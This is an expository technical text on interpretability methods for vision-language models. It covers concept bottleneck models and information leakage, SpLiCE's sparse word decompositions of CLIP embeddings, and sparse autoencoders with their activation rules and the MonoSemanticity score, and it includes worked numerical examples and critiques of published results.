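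A similar thing happens in a CBM, even though the class name is absent. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, cite an experiment from an earlier method, LM4CV, in which randomly selected concepts performed nearly as well as carefully chosen ones once there were enough of them. They also prove why this should happen. For example, if an embedding is (3, 1) and two arbitrary concepts have directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), the scores are 4 and 2. Neither score means anything, but half their sum is 3 and half their difference is 1, so a linear layer can recover the embedding from the scores and do whatever it could have done with the embedding itself.

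The same holds in higher dimensions. Srivastava and colleagues draw k random concept directions in a d-dimensional embedding space and ask how well a linear layer on the k resulting scores can imitate a linear classifier on the embedding itself. Their upper bound on the expected squared error is proportional to 1 − k/d, so it reaches zero when k equals d. Embeddings of random words need only point in enough different directions, even though they are not strictly random. LaBo's default settings give 10,000 phrases for the 200 bird species, while the CLIP embeddings it uses have 768 entries. With that many phrases, high accuracy is not evidence that their meaning matters.

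Srivastava and colleagues respond by limiting the number of concepts and reporting it. Their Number of Effective Concepts, or NEC, is the average number of concepts with a nonzero weight for a class, and they compare methods by their accuracy at an NEC of 5. Five random directions out of several hundred dimensions preserve very little information, so a model that does well under this limit needs concepts that are informative in themselves. To get such concepts, they run an object detector over the training images, discard every phrase it never finds, and train g on the rest. This removes entries such as "loud music", which was in Label-free CBM's list. Across five benchmarks, their model beat earlier methods at an NEC of 5 by between 4.27% and 51.09%.

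### What a single score can hide

The number of concepts doesn't limit how much information each score can carry. If a model gives "black wings" a score of 0.91 for crows and 0.97 for ravens, a person reads both as "yes", but f can use the difference in the second decimal to tell the two birds apart. This is information leakage, in which a concept score carries information about the label, or about other concepts, that the concept's true value does not. The random-word result is an extreme case, since those scores have no relevant meaning.

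*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective, which rewards a score for predicting its concept but never penalises it for containing other information. The paper's clearest demonstration uses MPI3D, a dataset of simple objects on a robot arm. The task is to name the object's shape from concepts such as its colour and size, which give little information about shape. An ordinary CBM still got 99.9% right, while variants that pass only yes-or-no concept values to f got 24.2%. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as accuracy above what the best possible predictor could achieve from the true concepts. By that definition, about three quarters of the ordinary CBM's accuracy is leakage.

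Almudévar and colleagues then trained a model to prevent this leakage. Each yes-or-no concept has a target score of 3 if it is present and −3 if it is absent, and training penalises scores for straying from their targets, so that a score's exact value can't also encode the species. Under the strictest penalty, accuracy on MPI3D fell to 24.9%, although every model still predicted the concepts perfectly. On photographs, where the concepts are relevant to the task, accuracy fell much less, from 77.6% to 73.5% on birds and from 91.1% to 88.7% on a set of 50 animal classes. Ordinary CBMs on real tasks thus seem to get most of their accuracy from the concepts rather than from leakage, but the evidence isn't conclusive, because a model trained without leakage may learn to use its concepts better.

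Measuring leakage directly is harder. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tests four kinds of CBM with two published measures, one of extra information about the label and one of extra information about other concepts. An energy-based CBM, which scores how well concepts and labels go together, showed almost no leakage on either measure because it predicts the label from the image and bypasses its concepts. Almudévar and colleagues examined the internal representation of the same design and found that, on one dataset, it kept more irrelevant information than an ordinary network did. A low leakage score can therefore mean that the concepts are clean, or that the model doesn't use them.

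### Whether leakage has to go

Some leakage may be useful. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a strict bottleneck discards information the task requires. In its experiment on birds with only 22 concepts, a CBM with independent training got 47.6% right. A model with the same concepts and 500 additional unnamed neurons got 73.3% right and predicted the concepts about equally well.

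Such side channels usually make corrections useless, since f can predict the label without the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga prevents this with an additional loss, the label error after every concept has been set to its true value. A model trained with this loss responds to corrections and appears to use the concepts sensibly. For each species, he compared the model's five largest weights with those of the strict CBM, and on average 4.3 were for the same concepts. Two strict CBMs trained from different random starts shared 4.5, while a model trained without the additional loss shared only 2.0 with the strict CBM.

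This shows that leakage and correction are compatible. It is a weaker argument about readability, because the five largest weights may agree while 500 small ones determine much of the prediction, which is also why sparsity was needed. The 22 named concepts don't account for the 26-point gain, so it must come from something else. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict CBM with an incomplete list can't fully explain its predictions either. But those predictions do follow entirely from its concepts, even though they are wrong more often. His model is the better choice for a user who mainly wants the right species, with a partial explanation and a chance to correct it, but an auditor who has to know everything the decision depended on can't use it.

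Even the claim about corrections needs qualifying, because people rarely check every concept, and correcting only some can make predictions worse. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, examines this problem. Suppose the right output is 1, the model scores a concept at 0.7 when its true value is 1, and the side channel has learned to add the missing 0.3. Correcting the concept raises the total to 1.3, which makes a correct prediction wrong. Verghese and colleagues prove that corrections can do arbitrarily large harm, however close a model comes to meeting the conditions that Espinosa Zarlenga had proposed for harmless leakage.

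They then trained models on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, correcting all 50 concepts helped slightly on average. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average error was at some point higher than with no corrections at all. Verghese and colleagues added a penalty for any single correction that makes the prediction worse, which reduced the share to 51.4% and left accuracy almost unchanged, at about 78%. With the penalty, the average loss at the worst point was only 0.0004 above its starting value, compared with 0.0054 without it. Both figures are averages over many birds, so a user who corrects one concept on one photograph still can't be sure that the prediction will improve.

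## Writing an image embedding as a few words: SpLiCE

The designer of a concept bottleneck model chooses concepts that separate particular classes, but someone who wants to know what an image shows, or what a million images have in common, may have no classes in mind. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2024) describes a method that rewrites any CLIP image embedding as a short weighted list of ordinary words. The method needs no training because the atoms of its dictionary are CLIP's embeddings of 15,000 common words and phrases. It only has to find a sparse code for each image.

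One photograph in the SpLiCE paper has the caption "A knife stabbing an orange with a sad face." Its seven largest weights are on "vitamin c" (0.10), "oranges" (0.08), "fresh orange" (0.06), "depression" and "unhappy" (0.04 each), and "food background" and "macro shot" (0.03 each). These cover the fruit, the expression and how close the camera is. The knife isn't among the seven, and a list of this kind couldn't show that the knife is going into the orange rather than lying beside it.

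### Choosing the words

Bhalla and colleagues wanted a vocabulary that covers whatever CLIP may have learned, so they took it from the kind of text that CLIP learns from. They counted the one- and two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400m, a collection of 400 million captioned images used to train many versions of CLIP, leaving out captions flagged as unsafe, such as sexual ones. They then removed entries until no two had a cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular. They also removed any two-word phrase that was that similar to the average of its two words, since the separate words could express the same meaning. From the rest they kept the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common pairs, such as "birthday party".

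The CLIP model in SpLiCE's main experiments produces 512-dimensional embeddings, so the dictionary has about 29 atoms per dimension, and many different codes can reproduce the same image embedding exactly.

The exact source of the words matters little, at least on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures in 100 classes. SpLiCE was almost as accurate there with 10,000 words from the captions of MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs, as with 10,000 from LAION. Cutting either list to 5,000 words lowered the accuracy, as did using concepts that a language model had written for a bottleneck model.

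### Moving images and words into the same region

CLIP's training gives an image and its caption similar embeddings, but images as a group still lie in a different region of the space from texts. Researchers call this the modality gap. On MSCOCO, Bhalla and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of about 0.3 between two images or two captions, but close to zero between an image and a caption. Images and captions form separate cones. A weighted sum of word embeddings with no negative weights stays within the words' cone, so it can't come close to an image embedding.

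SpLiCE corrects for this by centring the embeddings. It subtracts the average image embedding, estimated on MSCOCO, from each image embedding and the average word embedding from each word embedding, then rescales every result to length 1. After this, all three average similarities are about zero. To convert the weighted sum of words back into an embedding that can be compared with the outputs of CLIP's text encoder, SpLiCE rescales the sum, adds the average image embedding and rescales again.

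Subtracting an average could also remove content. Bhalla and colleagues checked this by decomposing the average image itself, and got words such as "flickr", "posed" and "pics", which mostly describe photographs in general. After centring, a weight measures how far an image departs from an average photograph in the direction of a word, so the list will understate anything that most photographs share.

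### Finding the weights

Write x for the centred image embedding and d_k for the centred embedding of word k. Ideally, SpLiCE would find the smallest set of words whose weighted sum has a cosine similarity with x of at least 1 − ε, for some small ε. In practice, it minimises the L1 norm instead of the count and solves this problem for each image:

minimise ½‖x − Σ z_k d_k‖² + λ Σ z_k, with every z_k ≥ 0

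The paper's objective is twice this one, which gives the same solution. As in Olshausen and Field's objective, the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. No weight is negative, so the L1 norm is the sum of the weights. A word enters the list only if its dot product with the part of x that the other words leave unexplained exceeds λ. Statisticians call this kind of regression the lasso. The problem is convex, so a standard solver can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

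The penalty also shrinks every weight, which is one reason the weights in the orange photograph are so small. The weights aren't probabilities, so a weight of 0.10 on "vitamin c" doesn't mean CLIP assigns it a 10% probability.

SpLiCE requires non-negative weights because a negative amount of most concepts, such as "tiger", has no clear meaning. Even when a word has an antonym, the CLIP embeddings of the two words don't point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.14 after centring for 71 pairs of antonyms, while opposite vectors would have −1. The vocabulary therefore has to contain both "day" and "night".

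### Dog, grass and park

A small example shows which word weights minimize the objective. The vocabulary has three words, embedded in two dimensions as dog (1, 0), grass (0, 1) and park (0.8, 0.6). The image shows a dog on grass, its embedding is (0.8, 0.6), and λ is 0.1.

| Code | Half the squared error | Penalty | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog 0.8, grass 0.6 | 0 | 0.140 | 0.140 |
| dog 0.7, grass 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.120 | 0.130 |
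| park 1 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| park 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.090 | 0.095 |

The solution contains only park, with a weight of 0.9. This leaves a remainder of (0.08, 0.06), whose dot products with dog and grass are 0.08 and 0.06, too small for either word to get a nonzero weight. A search for lists containing "dog" will therefore miss this photograph, even though 0.8 dog plus 0.6 grass rebuilds the image exactly.

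The solver is working correctly here. An atom that points in the same direction as the image embedding needs less total weight than two atoms on either side of it, so the solver will select a word for a whole scene over the words for its parts whenever the vocabulary contains one. "Park" plays the role that "sidewalktree" played for Peng, Kleinberg and Garg. If we delete it from the vocabulary, the solution becomes dog 0.7 and grass 0.5, although the image and its embedding haven't changed.

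Real lists seem to behave in both ways. Most of the words that SpLiCE selects are nouns, and Bhalla and colleagues suspect that nouns take the place of adjectives, as "lemon" can stand for "yellow" and "fruit". SpLiCE also uses several words to describe a single breed. Its main words for ImageNet's curly-coated retrievers include "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog", which fit the breed well because these dogs are usually black and have a coat like a poodle's. If the vocabulary had included the breed's name, the list might have contained only that name.

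The same three words show the effect of banning negative weights. Suppose "dog" is missing from the vocabulary and the image is a dog alone, at (1, 0). With negative weights allowed, the solution is park 1 and grass −0.5, which describes a dog as a park with some grass removed. Without negative weights, the solution is park 0.7, which fits the embedding less well and is easier to read, but is equally wrong. In the experiments, too, allowing negative weights slightly improved the reconstruction, but the selected words matched human captions less closely.

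### How many words an image needs

Bhalla and colleagues set λ so that most images get between 5 and 20 words, and they recommend 10 to 30. They base this recommendation on studies finding that people best follow explanations with fewer than 32 concepts and name up to 20 properties when describing an object. The recommended range therefore reflects how much people can read, and doesn't measure how many concepts an image contains.

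To measure how much information such a short list loses, the SpLiCE paper tests it on zero-shot classification, in which CLIP classifies an image without training on the classes. CLIP compares the image's embedding with the text embeddings of captions such as "A photo of a dog" and "A photo of a cat", and chooses the closest. The table gives the accuracy with the original embeddings and with embeddings rebuilt from 20 to 35 words.

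| Dataset | Original embedding | Rebuilt from words |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 90% | 86% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 67% | 66% |
| STL10 (ten classes) | 96% | 96% |
| VOC 2007 (objects in everyday scenes) | 92% | 83% |

On VOC 2007 the error rate roughly doubles, from 8% to 17%, although the paper calls these drops minor. The loss disappears with 512 words per image, as many as the embedding has dimensions, and ImageNet accuracy is 55.2% with either the words or the original embedding. But a list of 512 words is too long to be readable, and as Srivastava and colleagues showed for bottleneck models, even arbitrary directions preserve an embedding if there are enough of them.

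Using words as atoms does matter when the lists are short. Bhalla and colleagues also ran SpLiCE with 15,000 random directions as atoms and with dictionaries fitted to the embeddings of MSCOCO images or captions. At the same number of active atoms, the word dictionary gave much higher zero-shot accuracy than any of these. The test favours words because it compares the rebuilt embedding with text, and because the vocabulary probably contains many of the class names. The vocabulary lacks some ImageNet classes, such as "red-breasted merganser", and adding the class names raised accuracy considerably.

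They also trained linear classifiers, but these results are less informative. On CIFAR-100, a classifier trained on CLIP's embeddings scored 0.97 on the original embeddings and 0.96 on embeddings rebuilt from three words. Because three words do nearly as well as 117, this test shows little about what the longer list adds.

Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) measured larger losses in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, where they ran SpLiCE as a baseline for their own method, GRACE. With SpLiCE, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 61.9% to 42.9%. The share of images for which CLIP's first choice of caption was correct fell from 67.2% to 36.4% on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, and from 51.9% to 32.3% on MSCOCO. Finding the right caption among many similar ones takes more detail than telling an elephant from a clock, so it is a harder test of a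 short list of words.

GRACE also lost a lot, reaching 48.0% on ImageNet and 48.5% on Flickr30k with a different vocabulary. Much of the loss may therefore come from reducing an image to a few words, whichever method chooses them.

In a user study, Bhalla and colleagues showed people twenty ImageNet photographs, each with the top six concepts from two methods. Participants found SpLiCE's concepts more relevant to the image and more informative than those from Label-free CBM and another concept-based method. But the study used only images that the model had classified correctly, so it doesn't show whether the concepts help people notice errors.

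### What the words leave out

The residual, which is what remains of the embedding after subtracting the weighted sum of words, is large. Reconstructions from words were often no closer to the original embedding in cosine similarity than reconstructions from random directions, although they were much better for classification.

The evidence only partly supports Bhalla and colleagues' conclusion that the words capture the meaning in the embedding and the residual holds the rest, such as camera orientation and lighting. SpLiCE's lists include words for some of these other properties, such as "macro shot" and "blackandwhite bw". More importantly, using the rebuilt embeddings to classify images and find captions produces more errors, which wouldn't happen if the residual contained nothing meaningful. The residual probably includes differences between duck species, the positions of objects, and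 concepts whose weights the penalty has pushed to zero.

A list of words can still be useful when the embedding rebuilt from it is poor. Peirone and colleagues used a newer encoder to score the similarity of pairs of videos, and compared the scores with human judgements of how alike the videos were in their actions, subjects, objects, location and order of events. Scores from the original embeddings had an average rank correlation of 0.52 with the human judgements, and scores from embeddings rebuilt by SpLiCE had 0.45. But comparing SpLiCE's word weights directly gave 0.51, and comparing GRACE's weights gave 0.56.

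### Auditing a dataset and editing a classifier

Since SpLiCE needs no labels, it can summarise a whole collection of images. Bhalla and colleagues decomposed every image in a class and combined the weights. For the class "woman" in CIFAR-100, "bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten most common concepts. For "man", the only clothing words in the top fifty were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". When they looked at the pictures, they found that at least 70 of the 600 images of women showed them in bikinis, in underwear or partly undressed. A classifier trained on this data could learn to use bare skin as a sign of "woman".

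They found a similar pattern in ImageNet, where "lilac flowers" ranked high for monarch butterflies. Nearly half of the monarch photographs in the validation set contain purple flowers. In both cases, a person used the list to decide where to look and then confirmed the pattern by eye. This works even if some of the words are wrong, but it can't reveal a bias for which the vocabulary has no word.

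Editing is a harder test of SpLiCE, because deleting a word should delete the concept. Bhalla and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, by setting the weights of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero.

| Zero-shot accuracy | Gender | Glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP embedding | 98% | 91% |
| Rebuilt from words | 97% | 88% |
| Rebuilt without the glasses words | 96% | 69% |

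The edit mostly worked as intended, since recognition of glasses fell by 19 points and recognition of gender by one. With a linear classifier trained on the word weights, accuracy fell from 88% to 59% for glasses and from 89% to 85% for gender. If half of the test faces wore glasses, guessing would score 50%, so the weights of other words probably still held some information about glasses.

The second edit was meant to improve a classifier. In Waterbirds, a dataset built to contain a misleading cue, most landbirds appear against land and most waterbirds against water. A linear classifier on the word weights recognised 98% of landbirds on land but only 48% of waterbirds on land. It seemed to be relying on words for the background. In the training images, "bamboo" had an average weight of 0.0196 for landbirds and 0.0007 for waterbirds. After Bhalla and colleagues removed "bamboo", "hiking",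 "rainforest" and all the forest words, accuracy rose to 60% on waterbirds on land and fell by only one percentage point on landbirds on land. The classifier still mislabelled two in five waterbirds on land, perhaps because other words also carry information about the background, or because many of these birds are hard to recognise.

Such edits work only on a classifier whose input is the words or the embedding rebuilt from them. A classifier that still gets the original embedding also gets the residual, and can detect the glasses from it. Discarding the residual therefore helps with editing but lowers accuracy.

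### When the words can be trusted

Bhalla and colleagues list conditions under which a sparse code in words must exist. The conditions are that an image contains few concepts, that CLIP encodes only those concepts, that their contributions add up, and that the image and text encoders give each concept the same direction. The proof also requires that a word's embedding be the direction of its concept. They don't claim that all of this holds exactly.

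The SpLiCE paper tested whether CLIP's embeddings add up by placing one photograph in the top left quarter of a blank image and another in the bottom right, then finding the weighted sum of their separate embeddings that best matched the embedding of the combined image. For ImageNet photographs, the best weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45, close to an even mixture, and the weighted sum had a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the real embedding. So CLIP's embeddings add up roughly. But a cosine of 0.76 accounts for only about 58% of the squared length, and this was an easy case because the two photographs occupy separate parts of the image and don't interact.

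Whether text directions match image directions is harder to check. Centring gives the two groups of embeddings the same centre, but they can still differ in shape. Peirone and colleagues argue that this difference makes it impossible to reconstruct images exactly from words, and that SpLiCE is wrong to try. GRACE instead learns a single rotation for all the word embeddings, which preserves the angles between them. It is trained to keep the similarities between rebuilt images close to those between the originals. GRACE did better than SpLiCE in most of their tests, but it needs training and used a different vocabulary, so we can't attribute the improvement to the rotation alone.

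They also illustrate the risk of relying on a few heavily weighted words. When they deleted one word from a video's list, its SpLiCE similarity to another video dropped sharply, although the two videos shared their subject, location and objects. The similarity under GRACE, which spreads its weights more evenly, changed little. They present this as an example rather than a measured average, but it fits the case of the park, where the whole description depends on a single word.

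A word's meaning to a reader can also differ from its role in the embedding. "Benefit" is one of the main words for ImageNet's class "face powder", which makes sense only to someone who knows the cosmetics brand. "Doll" appears for "kimono", although every photograph in the class shows a real person. The word may reflect an association that CLIP learned from its captions, and a reader who takes it as a description of the picture will be misled. Negation is a more serious problem. When Bhalla and colleagues put "not" in front of each word in the vocabulary, the new embedding had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 with the old one, even after centring. If the vocabulary included "not snow", SpLiCE might therefore assign it to pictures full of snow.

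SpLiCE's vocabulary also has gaps. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) points out that its words are all English and that the safety filter removed terms for nudity and violence, although CLIP encodes both. A user therefore can't find and suppress such content with this vocabulary. The paper instead uses ConceptNet, a multilingual database with more than 1.3 million concepts. This fills many of the gaps, but it also adds more words like "park", each of which can replace several simpler ones.

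Another proposal is to derive the directions from the images. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* that if a fixed vocabulary can't express the true concepts, some reconstruction error is unavoidable, and the lower bound on that error grows with the mismatch. They present this as a weakness of SpLiCE, but the theorem counts a concept as expressible if any weighted combination of words gives its direction, even if it uses many words or negative weights. With 15,000 words in 512 dimensions, such a combination almost certainly exists for every direction, which makes the lower bound zero. SpLiCE's error more likely comes from its restriction to a few positive weights.

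The experiments by Zhao and colleagues are better evidence for learned directions. They find the directions along which a set of image embeddings varies most, then rotate them so that each image has large weights on only a few. With similar numbers of concepts, this method reconstructed ImageNet embeddings much more accurately than SpLiCE did. On Waterbirds, removing the background directions from a set of 50 raised zero-shot accuracy on the worst-performing group from 38.1% to 60.7%. But someone has to name the directions afterwards, and because they are perpendicular, there can be no more of them than the embedding has dimensions, a limit that sparse autoencoders don't have.

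## Learning a dictionary from CLIP: sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its atoms from the embeddings instead of using a fixed list of words as SpLiCE does, so an atom can represent a property that the list has no word for. However, its features start without names and may not match any concept. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) devised a score for the similarity between images that activate the same feature, and applied it to thousands of features.

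### Clusters and factors

Researchers had already split the activations of vision networks into concepts without labels. In 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues presented ACE (Automatic Concept-based Explanations), which cuts the images of one class into segments, enlarges each segment to the size of a whole image, and clusters the segments by the activations they produce in the network. For police cars, one cluster might contain wheels and another stretches of road. In the dictionary formula, the centre of each cluster is an atom, and each segment's code has a single nonzero weight, equal to 1, so a segment that shows a wheel on a road can belong to only one of the two clusters.

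CRAFT, which Fel and colleagues presented in 2023, removes this restriction by using non-negative matrix factorisation. It writes the activations of many image crops as the rows of a table A, then approximates A as the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries, A ≈ UW. The rows of W are the atoms and the rows of U are the codes, so a crop can be 0.7 wheel and 0.4 road. Because no entry is negative, the parts can add up but never cancel. This only works if the activations have no negative entries, which is true of many convolutional networks but not of the embeddings from CLIP's vision transformer.

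Both methods usually look for at most a few dozen concepts within one class. An SAE learns thousands of atoms for all classes at once, and its atoms can have negative entries. It also computes the code of a new image in a single pass, whereas CRAFT has to solve a small optimisation problem.

### Inside the autoencoder

An SAE has an encoder of its own, a single layer that is separate from the image encoder whose embeddings it processes. For an embedding x, the SAE computes

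a_k = w_k · (x − b) + c_k

z_k = σ(a_k)

x̂ = b + Σ z_k d_k

The first line is the SAE's encoder. It subtracts the offset b and takes the dot product of the result with a reading direction w_k for each feature. Some SAEs also add a constant c_k, while Pach and colleagues leave it out. The activation function σ then sets most of these values to zero, which gives the sparse code z. The third line is the decoder, which is the dictionary formula again and produces the rebuilt embedding x̂. Training adjusts w, c, d and b together to minimise

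‖x − x̂‖² + λ × sparsity penalty

The designer chooses the number of features, usually by multiplying the number of dimensions in the embedding by an expansion factor. The CLIP model that Pach and colleagues studied has a final embedding of 768 dimensions, so an expansion factor of 64 gives 49,152 features.

Suppose embeddings have three dimensions and a trained SAE has four features, whose atoms are dog (1, 0, 0), snow (0, 1, 0), sledge (0, 0, 1) and beach (0, −0.8, 0.6). The reading directions are the same as the atoms, every c_k is zero, and b is (0.2, 0.1, 0.1). The activation function is TopK with K = 2, which keeps the two largest values. A photograph of a dog in snow beside a sledge has the embedding (1.0, 0.7, 0.4).

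1. Subtracting b gives (0.8, 0.6, 0.3).
2. The dot products with the four reading directions are 0.8 for dog, 0.6 for snow, 0.3 for sledge and −0.3 for beach.
3. TopK keeps dog and snow, so the code is (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0).
4. The decoder adds 0.8 times the dog atom and 0.6 times the snow atom to b, which gives (1.0, 0.7, 0.1).

Only the last entry is wrong, because the sledge is missing from the code. The squared error is 0.09, about 8% of the squared length of the centred embedding.

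A photograph of an empty beach is a harder case. Suppose its centred embedding is exactly the beach atom. The beach feature correctly gets the value 1, but the sledge feature gets 0.6 because the two atoms overlap, so TopK wrongly lists a sledge. Training could turn the sledge feature's reading direction to (0, 0.75, 1), which is perpendicular to the beach atom, but then snow alone would give the sledge feature a value of 0.75. As with three concepts in two dimensions, dot products can't avoid every false reading. A solver would do better, but an SAE gives up some accuracy for speed and relies on its activation function to remove false readings.

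### Choosing which features stay active

The simplest activation function is ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. ReLU alone leaves too many features active, so Pach and colleagues describe a basic design that adds an L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the weights. As in SpLiCE, this penalty shrinks every weight. With λ = 0.2, the lowest-loss code for the dog photograph is 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 instead of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3.

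TopK avoids this because it needs no penalty. The designer sets the number of active features, K, directly, and those features keep their full values. Pach and colleagues use K = 20, while *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (Lanza, Lee and Wermter, 2026) uses K = 256 and 131,072 features on a model that processes both images and text. However, K is the same for every image, so a photo of a bare snowfield gets as many active features as one of a crowded market.

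BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of images. If the dog photograph shares a batch with a snowfield whose largest values are 0.9 and 0.1, an average of two features per image keeps the four largest values in the batch: 0.9 from the snowfield and 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 from the dog photograph. The sledge feature is therefore kept. An image's code shouldn't depend on which other images are processed with it, so after training Pach and colleagues replace the batch limit with a fixed threshold for each feature. Their SAEs, trained with K = 20, then averaged between 19 and 25 active features per image.

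JumpReLU learns such thresholds during training. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* that each feature has its own threshold and that the penalty applies directly to L0, the number of active features. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, so there is no shrinkage, and the number of active features can vary between images. Because L0 changes in jumps, training has to approximate its gradient.

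| Rule | Dog | Snow | Sledge | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value before the rule | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| ReLU with L1, λ = 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| TopK, K = 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| BatchTopK, average of 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| JumpReLU, all thresholds 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE, named after the nested Russian dolls, changes the reconstruction part of the loss and can be combined with any of these rules. The version that Pach and colleagues use reconstructs the embedding four times, from the first 6.25%, 18.75%, 43.75% and 100% of the features, and training minimises the sum of the four errors. The early features have to be useful for many images, which favours general concepts, while the later ones can add detail.

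Pach and colleagues checked whether such a hierarchy resembles a human-made one. They trained a Matryoshka SAE on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants, animals and other organisms, and matched the sizes of the nested groups to the number of categories at each level of the biological classification, from kingdoms to families. For each feature, they took the 16 images that activated it most and measured how far down the classification each pair still shared a category. The average depth was 3.33 for the first group of features, 2.92 for the second and 4.06 for the last. Later features are somewhat more specific, but the differences are small, and the first group, which has only three features, breaks the pattern.

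Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, nest the sets of active features instead. During training, their SAE rebuilds each embedding several times from the same code, using the 2 strongest features, then the 4 strongest, then 8, and so on up to the whole dictionary. The strongest few features must therefore give a rough version of the image, which the weaker ones refine. After training, a user can keep any number of the strongest features or every positive one.

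In tests on ImageNet with 6,144 features, an ordinary TopK SAE left 17.2% of the embeddings' variance unexplained with K = 64 and 1.1% with K = 256. The version of the hierarchical SAE that gives short codes more importance left 0.7%. Almost none of its features were dead (never active), compared with about 5% in the TopK SAEs.

Zaigrajew and colleagues report that the hierarchical SAE balances accuracy and sparsity better than earlier SAEs. But only about 83% of its weights are zero, which leaves roughly 1,050 features active on an average image, far too many to read. (Their sparsity figures are also hard to compare, because they report 90% zeros for the SAE with K = 256, although that limit implies almost 96%.) The design is more useful to a reader because its codes can be shortened. When they rebuilt embeddings from only the strongest features, an SAE trained with K = 32 was slightly better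 for very short lists, but it stopped improving soon after 32 features, while the hierarchical SAE kept improving.

### Scoring a feature by the images that activate it

Pach and colleagues reason that if a feature responds to a single concept, the images that activate it strongly should resemble one another. Their MonoSemanticity score measures this in three steps:

1. They run a large set of images through CLIP and the SAE, and rescale the feature's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Call the result for image n a_n.
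2. A second encoder, normally DINOv2, computes an embedding of each image, and s_nm is the cosine similarity of the embeddings of images n and m.
3. The score is the average similarity over all pairs of different images, where each pair counts in proportion to a_n × a_m:

score = Σ a_n a_m s_nm / Σ a_n a_m

Suppose two photographs of koalas have a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0 to a photograph of a ruler. A feature with activations of 1 and 0.8 for the koalas and 0.1 for the ruler has pair weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.08. Only the koala pair adds to the numerator, so the score is 0.72/0.98, or 0.73. Swapping the activations for the second koala and the ruler lowers the score to 0.09.

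The paper's printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. With that formula, a feature active on 50 of 50,000 images could score at most about one in a million, so the reported values must come from the weighted average that the text describes.

### What width and sparsity do to the score

Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on ImageNet embeddings from five places in CLIP, with expansion factors from 1 to 64. The table shows the results for Matryoshka SAEs on the final embedding, with K = 20.

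| Features | Best score | Average score | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (CLIP's own neurons) | 0.01 | 0.01 | – |
| 768 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 66.8% |
| 1,536 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 71.6% |
| 3,072 | 0.89 | 0.23 | 74.1% |
| 6,144 | 0.93 | 0.22 | 76.0% |
| 12,288 | 0.91 | 0.19 | 77.6% |
| 49,152 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 78.2% |

The paper's main comparison uses the best scores, which make SAEs look better than the averages do. A wider SAE has more features from which to choose the best. A score of 1.00 also requires images with nearly identical DINOv2 embeddings, so it may come from a feature that is active on only a few near-duplicates. The average score peaks at 3,072 features and then falls, although the number of high-scoring features keeps rising. The narrowest SAE is the most informative case because it has as many features as CLIP has neurons at that point. About 90% of its features still scored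 higher than the neurons, so the improvement doesn't depend on having more units.

Sparsity has a stronger effect on the average. With K = 50, the average was 0.07 and the SAE explained 74.9% of the variance. With K = 1, the average rose to 0.37, but the SAE explained only 31.3%. When only one feature can be active, it has to represent everything in the picture, and the SAE acts much like a clustering method. The images in a cluster resemble one another, which raises the average, but the SAE no longer separates an image into several concepts. Pach and colleagues chose K = 20 as a compromise.

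CLIP's best and worst neurons both score 0.01, probably because of the rescaling step. A neuron's activations are spread around a middle value, so an average image gets a weight near 0.5, and the millions of unrelated pairs with middling weights outweigh the few pairs at the top. Even a neuron whose strongest images all showed parrots would score close to the average similarity of two random images. Most SAE features avoid this problem because they are exactly zero on most images. The gap between 0.01 and 0.16 therefore partly reflects how often neurons and features are active, as well as how many concepts they respond to. The scores also depend on the encoder used to compare the images. When Pach and colleagues used a smaller CLIP model instead of DINOv2, the neurons averaged 0.48 and the SAE features between 0.54 and 0.62.

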